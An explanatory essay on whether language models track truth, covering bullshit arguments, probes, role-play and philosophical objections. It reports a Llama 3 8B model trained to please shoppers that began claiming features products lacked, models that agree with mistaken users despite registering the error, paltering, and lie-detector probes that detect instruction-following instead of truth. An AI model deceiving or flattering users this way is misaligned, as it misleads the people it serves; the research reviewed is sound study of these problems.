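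Hicks and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "bullshit". Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, whatever the intention. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, as when a politician pretends to be giving a history lesson. Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit and possibly hard bullshit too.

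*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to language models. The objection has some force against the claim about hard bullshit. We blame the politician because he could have checked his facts and didn't care to. But calling a statement soft bullshit makes no such accusation, so Hicks and colleagues can keep that part of their view.

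A better reply is that "without regard for the truth" can mean either without caring about the truth or without depending on it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading depends on the temperature, and nobody would call the reading bullshit. Hicks and colleagues therefore need their first premise, about design, to reach their conclusion. A thermometer's makers want it to be accurate, whereas a language model's makers supposedly want only convincing text.

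That premise fits pre-training much better than post-training. In post-training, developers reward models for correct answers and penalise at least some false ones, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this has reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers also want models to please users, so they are not designing for truth alone. Whether a model's statements depend on the truth therefore has to be measured, and the answer may vary between models and subjects.

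### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to do this. They reject the view that a machine can't have beliefs in any relevant sense, and compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the probability that it gives to the statement's being true. They then calculate the correlation r between belief and claim across many statements:

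Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Suppose an assistant is selling four phones. It thinks A and B each have a 90% chance of supporting 5G, and C and D each have a 10% chance. The table shows what three sellers would tell a customer who asked whether each phone supports 5G.

| Seller | A | B | C | D | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| Liar | no | no | yes | yes | −1 | 0 |
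| Indifferent | yes | no | yes | no | 0 | 1 |

The liar scores the same as the sincere seller because both base their answers on what they believe. A seller who is sincere but mistaken also scores 0, so the index separates honest mistakes from indifference, which a count of errors can't do. However, a high score can also come from a strong preference for one answer. Suppose there are 50 phones with 5G and 50 without, and a seller says "yes" about all of them except five that he believes lack 5G. His "no" answers are all sincere, but his index is 0.77.

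Liang and colleagues used the index in an imaginary shop, where a customer wants a particular feature and the assistant has information about the cheapest product. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small model, before and after training it with reinforcement learning to satisfy customers. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before the training | After the training |
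|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's multiple-choice answers suggested that it hadn't become confused about the products, but its beliefs had mostly stopped affecting what it told customers. Customers' ratings improved because the training rewarded their satisfaction before they found out what they had bought.

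This is the clearest evidence that training can make a model nearly indifferent to truth. But the model is small and old, and its training rewarded it for pleasing customers, a much narrower goal than a developer would use. After this training, it still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. It also answered the multiple-choice questions sensibly, so it could still distinguish true from false but had largely stopped using that distinction in its sales pitches.

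Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. All four became more common after the training. These counts deserve less weight than the index, because people agreed only slightly more than chance would predict about which passages contained each kind.

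Paltering is also an odd example of indifference to truth. A fund manager who mentions strong past returns and leaves out the risks has to make sure that what he says is true. If a model palters on purpose, it is using the concept of truth to mislead. Weasel words such as "this may help in some cases" could be an evasion or an honest statement of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want models to express more uncertainty, so a simple count of hedges could penalise the behaviour they recommend. A better test is whether the model hedges more when it is less sure.

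### From frequent error to a missing concept

The fact that models often state falsehoods doesn't by itself show that they don't understand truth, since even a conspiracy theorist who is wrong about nearly everything has the concept. What matters is whether a speaker would have said something different if the facts had been different or if the speaker had learned that the statement was false.

What models say mostly depends on what is true when the facts appear often in the training text or are supplied in the prompt. Models give the right answer when asked neutrally and avoid it when told to lie. Before it was trained in the shop, even Llama 3 8B usually changed its claim when the information about the product changed.

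The critics are closer to right about obscure details. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as "15 June", the real date cannot have influenced its answer, and it should have declined because it had been told to answer only if it knew. The truth can still affect whether a model answers. It did so to some extent for the four models that declined more questions when the penalty for errors rose, and newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon often decline without being told of a penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 declines much less often, and about a quarter of its answers to such questions are wrong.

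Claims that please the listener come closest to what Frankfurt described. A model under enough pressure to satisfy customers will say a phone has 5G regardless of its specification. A human salesman might do the same, though, and we would say he understood truth but didn't care about it.

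## Does anything inside a model track truth, even when it plays a part?

Training taught Llama 3 8B to tell customers whatever pleased them, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about the products sensibly. It may have kept the distinction between true and false but stopped using it in its sales pitches. Or it may have learned one way of answering multiple-choice questions and an unrelated way of writing sales pitches.

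The same doubt applies to the other tests. A model could lie on request using one trick, spot a wrong date using another, and resist a mistaken user with a third. A person who understands truth uses the same distinction between true and false in all three cases. Researchers can record what happens inside a model during each task and check whether the recordings have anything in common.

### How a truth probe works

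As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that sees one of these lists and nothing else. To build a linear probe for truth, researchers:

1. collect statements whose truth they are sure of, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and label each one true or false;
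2. feed the statements to the model one at a time, and record the activation vector at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement;
3. find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones;
4. test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different topic.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, which researchers call a truth direction if it leads from false statements to true ones. The fourth step is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred statements.

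### The first probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on statements about five topics, such as animals and companies, and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and an extra topic. Their best probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic.

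Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, without settling for 0.5 each. The probe had to minimise:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Nothing in this formula refers to the facts. The researchers hoped that if a model represents truth internally, following that representation would be an easy way to make the formula's value small. The method was often over 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But it was only 62% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

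Levinstein and Herrmann then tested both methods on statements containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Probes trained only on affirmative statements correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%. On LLaMA 30B, the method without labels scored 50% to 57%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Its probes had usually learned which statements contained "not". A probe can make the formula zero without any information about truth by giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one.

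A score of 37% is worse than guessing, so those probes had found something whose connection with truth reversed when "not" was added. For example, they might have detected whether the earth is associated with orbiting the sun, which is the same in both sentences.

### Separating truth from grammar

Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the negated statements were needed. They found that a model's activity varies with truth in two directions at once:

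activation ≈ topic average + τ × **g** + τ × p × **s**

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** always points from false statements to true ones. The direction **s** does the same for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. The table shows τ and τ × p for four statements.

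| Statement | Along **g** | Along **s** | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun. (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The sun orbits the earth. (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The sun does not orbit the earth. (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The earth does not orbit the sun. (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained on the first two statements can use either column or both. If it weights them equally, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If it gives more weight to **s** than to **g**, it gets the negated statements backwards, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did. Training on all four statements forces the probe to rely on **g**.

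Bürger and colleagues built a probe this way that was 94% accurate on topics outside its training data. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined with "and" or "or", although it was trained only on simple English sentences. The results on compound statements are some evidence that models represent how the truth of a whole claim depends on its parts, though a signal that weakened with each false part could produce some of these results too.

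They then gave Llama 3 8B short role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent telling a buyer about a house with termites. They collected 208 replies and set aside the half that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly lies. The probe was 94% accurate on the rest, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses related internal states when it reads a false statement about geography and when it tells a buyer a lie.

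### Why a text predictor might track truth

Levinstein and Herrmann dispute the sceptic's argument that a system that only predicts text can't track truth. They give the example of an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs accurate ones to make money. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to predict text may do better if it keeps track of what is true.

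They don't conclude that models actually do this. Some goals put little pressure on a system to be accurate, and predicting the next line of a horoscope is probably one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether predicting text in general creates enough pressure.

This could happen if, as Joshi and colleagues hypothesise, models learn features that truthful writers share. In one experiment, they trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training it on untruthful answers instead reduced the share to 10%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general.

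However, the improvement may have had nothing to do with truth, because "no" is often the right answer to these questions and a model could improve by learning to say it. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only slightly, from 54% to 59%, though untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

In a second experiment, the researchers controlled all the training text. They trained tiny models on equations from invented writers, using symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying a symbol to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. Some versions of the text included writers who were reliable about every symbol, while in others each writer was reliable about a different selection. The researchers then introduced a writer who had been reliable about three symbols, and tested which meaning the model predicted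 this writer would use for a fourth. The model consistently predicted the true meaning only if its training text had included a group of generally reliable writers.

Probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's activity, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one, roughly as a liar has to. But Joshi and colleagues warn that they don't know which features real models use to group truthful writers, and these may be superficial. A model that relied on a sober, well-edited style would classify most encyclopaedias correctly, but it would also classify a well-written hoax as truthful.

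### Statements that a model knows nothing about

A probe with two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, including "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Neither place exists, so the model has no knowledge to judge the statement by. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third label. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge makes it probable enough, false if that knowledge makes its negation probable enough, and neither otherwise.

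Researchers trained a probe to sort statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into "true", "false" and "neither", and tested it on 16 open models. They found that "neither" has its own internal signal, and that the signals for "true" and "false" are not mirror images of each other, which they would have to be if a single direction encoded truth. Common two-way probes transferred poorly between settings and were sometimes less accurate than asking the model.

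If models have an internal signal that they lack the information to answer, a model that invents a stranger's birthday could be answering despite that signal. But the evidence for the signal comes from made-up names, so the probe might instead have learned to recognise words the model had never seen. Real but obscure facts would be a better test.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that researchers label statements according to what people know. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that was never trained on text about Bissau has no basis for representing it as false. If researchers label it false in the probe's training data, the probe learns to reflect their knowledge as well as the model's.

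### Shared parts behind different behaviours

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared judging facts with agreeing with users (sycophancy) in twelve open models. The study measured how much each attention head's output changed between true and false statements, and between users with correct and incorrect opinions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. In the seven models also tested on instructed lying, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for lying.

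Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that models register a user's error and agree anyway. This is plausible for Gemma, which could still judge facts while agreeing with mistaken users more often. Qwen3 8B provides much weaker evidence, because its accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is what guessing would give if half the statements were true.

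The results also show that the shared heads aren't necessary for judging facts, so these models must have other ways of doing it. Many of the same heads were also involved when users expressed opinions on contested questions with no correct answer, but their output pointed in an unrelated direction. Two tasks can therefore use the same heads without using the same concept.

Meta's newer post-training for Llama 3.3 70B made it about a tenth as sycophantic as Llama 3.1 70B, but the two tasks still shared most of their top attention heads. This suggests the training mainly changed what the model did with its information about the error.

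### Playing a flat-earther

Suppose a model receives the instruction "You are a staunch flat-earther" and a user asks whether the earth is a globe. The model says no, although as the Assistant it would say yes. We could call this a lie, because the model has contradicted its neutral answer. We could call it a performance, since an actor who says the earth is flat isn't lying. Or the model might have taken on a flat-earther's beliefs for the length of the conversation.

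Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is central to how language models behave. The Assistant is a role too, so it isn't obvious why its beliefs should count as the model's own.

A model's internal activity can help show whether it temporarily adopts the beliefs of a character it plays. If the activity still marks "The earth is flat" as false while the model plays someone who believes it, the model's picture of the world probably hasn't changed. But no probe can distinguish a lie from a performance, because the difference depends on what the audience has been led to expect. A user who told the model to play the character knows that it is acting, but someone who meets the same character on a website may not.

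In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models playing historical characters such as Darwin temporarily believe what they say. They chose claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They scored these claims on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score by only 0.05. When someone challenged the claims, the model defended them just 14% of the time. It therefore seems much more likely that the model was playing a part than that it believed the claims.

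Deeper training, based on a written description of each character's voice and worldview, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. A third kind of training, which makes models behave badly across many subjects, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The difference between role-play and belief may therefore be a matter of degree that depends on how a model learned its part.

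The claims in the first experiment scored 0.43 after training, nearly halfway to true, but training had hardly raised their scores. Many old books assert these claims, so the probe may partly have tracked how often people have made a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### Truth, or something that usually goes with it?

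The experimenters had supplied the false claims themselves, so it was unclear whether the model would have made them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) therefore collected false answers that models themselves gave in character. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, an astrologer, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the Assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions where the Assistant was right and the character clearly wrong.

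They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the Assistant's neutral answer. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user whether or not the model was playing a part. Readers who would rather call these answers performances can still use the results.

The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work and measured how often each one scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A result of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false answer scored higher than every true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had results between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer came with an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction.

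To rule this out, they put both answers after the same character's instruction. They also wrote three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** the model reads a game in which wrong answers have been earning points, so the false answer becomes the likelier one.
- **The character's belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it is free to disagree with her.
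- **Compliance:** the instructions require square brackets, and the probe has to compare the correct answer "(13)" with the incorrect answer "[11]".

The table shows the results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
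| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On this model, each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Most failed the compliance test badly, giving higher scores to false answers in the right brackets than to true answers in the wrong ones. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Telling the truth and following instructions usually go together in an assistant's training, so a probe can easily detect one instead of the other.

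Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests on another model, Gemma 4 31B, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's instruction. A flat-earther who said that the earth is round would be lying, so a model that treated the question as addressed to the character might produce this reversal. Whatever the cause, passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere.

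### What the new probe shows

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with and without "not". They added questions with instructions that required the wrong answer. In one, the model is told to answer "No" to any question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe learned to score "Yes" as true, even though that answer broke the instruction and was extremely unlikely.

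The probe's perfect scores in the table are unsurprising because the researchers designed its training to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The characters are a better test because none of them appeared in that training. When both answers came after the same instruction, the probe scored 0.98 on Llama, 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Gemma 4. For the flat-earther on Llama, it scored 0.99. While the model plays this character, its activity still separates the character's false answers from true ones. This counts against the view that the model temporarily believes the earth is flat.

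The probe did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. The study used only brief instructions and single questions, so a model that drifts into a character over a long conversation might behave differently.

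These results support the view that models internally represent something close to the distinction between true and false, and that they usually still do so when playing a different character. But the results don't give researchers a reliable way to measure this in a new model or with a new kind of prompt. Even the best probe could be tracking something other than truth, because in every question about the characters, the true answer was also the Assistant's usual answer and, in most cases, the accepted one.

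Levinstein and Herrmann warned in 2023 that this problem would be hard to avoid. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they agree on, so a probe may learn to detect "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" instead of truth. Requiring consistent probabilities doesn't help, because the probability that a claim has one of these properties and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1.

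Tests with invented facts could distinguish between at least some of these possibilities. Suppose a model reads a reliable notice that the ferry leaves at ten, followed by letters from 20 passengers who all believe it leaves at noon. A probe that tracks truth should score "The ferry leaves at ten" higher than "The ferry leaves at noon", and one that tracks common belief should do the reverse. The experimenter could then have the model play one of the passengers and repeat the measurement.

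## Could a system pass every test without understanding truth?

A model that passed this test too might still have used a method nobody had thought of. Test designers have missed such methods before. The sentences in one test contained statistical clues to the answers, according to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. In one example, someone says that a tree crashed through the roof of their house and that they now have to get it "removed" or "repaired", and the reader has to work out what "it" is. The question seems to require the common sense that people remove fallen trees and repair roofs, but a model could have used the statistical clues instead.

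Some philosophers have a more basic objection, that even perfect performance on a flawless test wouldn't amount to understanding. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to rhyme when asked to write in that scheme. When shown its own words, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers think no person would give this combination of answers. They call it potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

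Their explanation starts with how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly, and if the set contains no more questions than it needs. In symbols, let f be a way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect uses of a concept, let f\* be the right way, and let F be all the ways in which people might sort them. The set S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which:

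if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f\*

This guarantee covers only the ways of sorting in F. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, it can answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong.

The same could happen with truth. Psychologists know that some four-year-olds call every statement true, so they include false statements in their tests. They don't check whether a child takes "true" to mean "written in the requested brackets", because no child would. But several probes that researchers trained to detect truth inside models detected this formatting instead.

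Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when they had to say whether something was an example of the concept, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

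A further experiment tested the models' self-consistency. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its original answer 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### Is the Potemkin result sound?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without understanding them. If so, giving a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The post also says that people should have been given the same tasks for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues instead offer only examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make.

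The post's author also complains that the researchers doubled their error rates, making the rates look worse. The researchers did double the rate for classification, which the paper reports as 55%, but the post wrongly halves the other two rates as well. Even with the lower figures, the post's author regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

The researchers tried a stricter keystone, which also required a model to classify some examples correctly, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time would answer all ten correctly in 60% of attempts.

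They also had models grade their own answers to related questions, after asking the models to make some of those answers slightly wrong. About 31% of the grades didn't match whether the model had been asked for a right or wrong answer, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Some of these mismatches may have little to do with misunderstanding, because models are poor at making deliberate mistakes. A model that was asked for a wrong answer, accidentally wrote a correct one and then graded it as correct would count as having failed.

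The study is therefore weak evidence about today's models, but its argument about keystones doesn't depend on the error rates. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence that models take different shortcuts from people. It compared the rules that people and models gave for solving puzzles about patterns in grids. Among the rules that worked, 5% of people's and 19% of models' weren't what the puzzles' designers had intended. Models also referred to objects less often in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people didn't.

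*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) suggests that researchers learn from the study of animals, where this is an old problem. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because people relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. Hans had learned to watch for this, whereas a child who answers sums correctly has almost certainly learned to add.

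### Searle's room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that a computer couldn't understand anything just by running a program. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back characters that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He says a computer does only what he does in the room.

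Suppose someone passes Searle the Chinese for "The ferry leaves at noon", and he follows the rulebook and replies, in Chinese, "That's false." He has rejected the claim without knowing that it was about a ferry, or even that he has rejected anything. If this is a good objection to the claim that a language model understands truth, evidence from inside the model won't answer it, because Searle could also follow a rulebook to write down every number that the model computes.

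The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But once the man had memorised the rules, he could correctly answer when the ferry leaves if someone asked him in Chinese, though not if they asked in English. If they showed him a new timetable in Chinese, his next Chinese answer would change. Some process in his head would be keeping track of the ferry, although he couldn't consult it in English. His own ignorance therefore doesn't show that this process lacks understanding, so the thought experiment doesn't prove Searle's conclusion. It doesn't show that the room understands either.

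### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as intelligently as a person and pass any test of whether it understands truth that fits within the hour, but it only looks up stored replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

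He is right that such a machine wouldn't understand truth, but the machine isn't a serious explanation of how a language model works. If a person could say only 1,000 different things at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ conversations. The largest models in the lie-detection study by the UK AI Security Institute have about 10¹² parameters. A model can store only a tiny fraction of the conversations it can have, so it must work out most of its replies.

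A model could still have memorised the answers to popular questions and guessed the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes two experiments in which small models did more than memorise and guess. In one, researchers trained a model to do addition that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method and solved the new sums too.

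In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on written moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then used probes to read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited this activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that suited that position. It also did equally well on games that began with an opening move they had left out of its training. These experiments show that a model can learn more than a list of answers, but not that large models always do, so researchers still have to check each test for memorised answers.

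### Learning meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus listens in and learns which messages usually follow which, until it can imitate one of them. Then the other person invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus, which has never seen anything on land, won't understand what a catapult is or how it works.

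Unlike Searle and Block, they predict that the system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" (quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein). This prediction can be tested, and some evidence counts against it. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, the numerical codes that computers use for shades of red. It could then work out which codes belonged to shades of blue, so it had learned something from text about how colours relate to each other.

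Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they think it could form hypotheses about the world that produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that models do this. They also note that cats cause people to write about cats, so a model trained on that text is indirectly connected to cats, and that many models now learn from images as well. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) adds that people define most words using other words. A few words must get their meaning in some other way, but we understand "perpetual motion machine" without ever having seen one.

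Understanding truth may require less contact with the outside world than understanding catapults does. When a model has a harbour notice in its prompt, it can compare the claim "The notice gives the time as ten" with the notice itself. It can also check claims about numbers. So even if Bender and Koller were right that a model can't think about ferries, it might still tell true claims about text or arithmetic from false ones.

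### Attributing the mental states that best explain behaviour

Interpretationists disagree with Searle about what it is to have a belief. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both defended versions of the view that someone has whatever beliefs and desires best explain their behaviour, and that there is no further fact about what is really in their mind. If a model tells travellers that the ferry leaves at ten, says noon when told to lie, and corrects a clerk who says noon, perhaps the best explanation is that it believes the ferry leaves at ten.

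Block's machine seems to refute interpretationism, because its behaviour would support the same explanation in terms of beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that an explanation is the best one only if it beats its rivals. Once someone opens the machine and finds the stored conversations, they can predict everything it will say from the list, and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The same reply applies to Davidson's heat-seeking missile. Interpretationism therefore allows internal evidence to count, though it doesn't require anyone to look inside before attributing a belief.

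Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether models have beliefs into two parts. They first argue that models have internal states that represent the world. These states carry information, affect what the models say, and support familiar patterns of reasoning. Their structure also resembles that of the things they represent, and training selects them because they are useful. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because this would also require stable dispositions to act. They think the way models play games suggests such dispositions but doesn't settle the matter.

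Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and claim that ChatGPT and similar systems understand, know, believe, want and intend things. They reject arguments that a model is "just" some simple mechanism. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives a good example of what such arguments leave out. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good advice about baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that critics who say "just" often don't specify which ability is missing.

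Critics who specify what models lack usually name a body, a connection between words and things, or mental states that are about something in their own right. Cappelen and Dever reply that models don't lack these things, or that understanding doesn't require them, often by comparing models with people who have unusual capacities. A paralysed person, for example, doesn't understand any less. Such comparisons are a good way to show that no single ability is essential. But no human lacks all of these things at once, so the comparisons can't show that a system lacking all of them would understand.

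*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also objects that Cappelen and Dever neglect hard questions about what a chatbot could mean by its words. The objection matters most for assertion and lying, where the speaker's intentions are important.

### Shanahan's middle position

People often cite Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) for the view that models understand nothing. The paper argues that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. According to *Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan thinks that when we give a model the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is", we are really asking which word is likely to come next, given the text it learned from.

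Shanahan (2024) says in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that readers were wrong to take this as a dismissal of language models. The bare-bones model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot, and he finds that system far more interesting. In the original paper, he ties belief in the full sense to the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, which includes updating on evidence from the world. A simple chatbot can do little of this, but a system that can look up the timetable or use a camera to check whether the ferry has left can do more.

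Shanahan treats understanding as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes or no. His position also suggests testing whole systems instead of language models alone. But a system with a camera can still ignore the camera's input, so giving a model more access to the world doesn't guarantee that it will use the distinction between true and false.

### Four criteria applied to one claim

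Herrmann and Levinstein, who had shown that the early truth probes failed on the word "not", later proposed a standard for better ones. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief. Suppose a model has read that the ferry leaves at ten and carries geese for free, and a probe reads its internal activity as marking "The ferry leaves at ten" as true.

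- **Accuracy.** The probe's readings should usually be correct, both for this claim and for others that the model ought to know. They needn't be correct for disputed questions in economics.
- **Coherence.** The probe should also read "Ten is when the ferry leaves" as true, and "The ferry doesn't leave at ten" and "The ferry leaves at ten and geese pay full fare" as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same probe should work on claims about sums and capital cities without further training.
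- **Use.** If an experimenter edits the activity so that it marks the claim as false, the model should stop telling travellers to arrive by ten.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what they mean by "use" with a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter changes the model's internal activity so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper.

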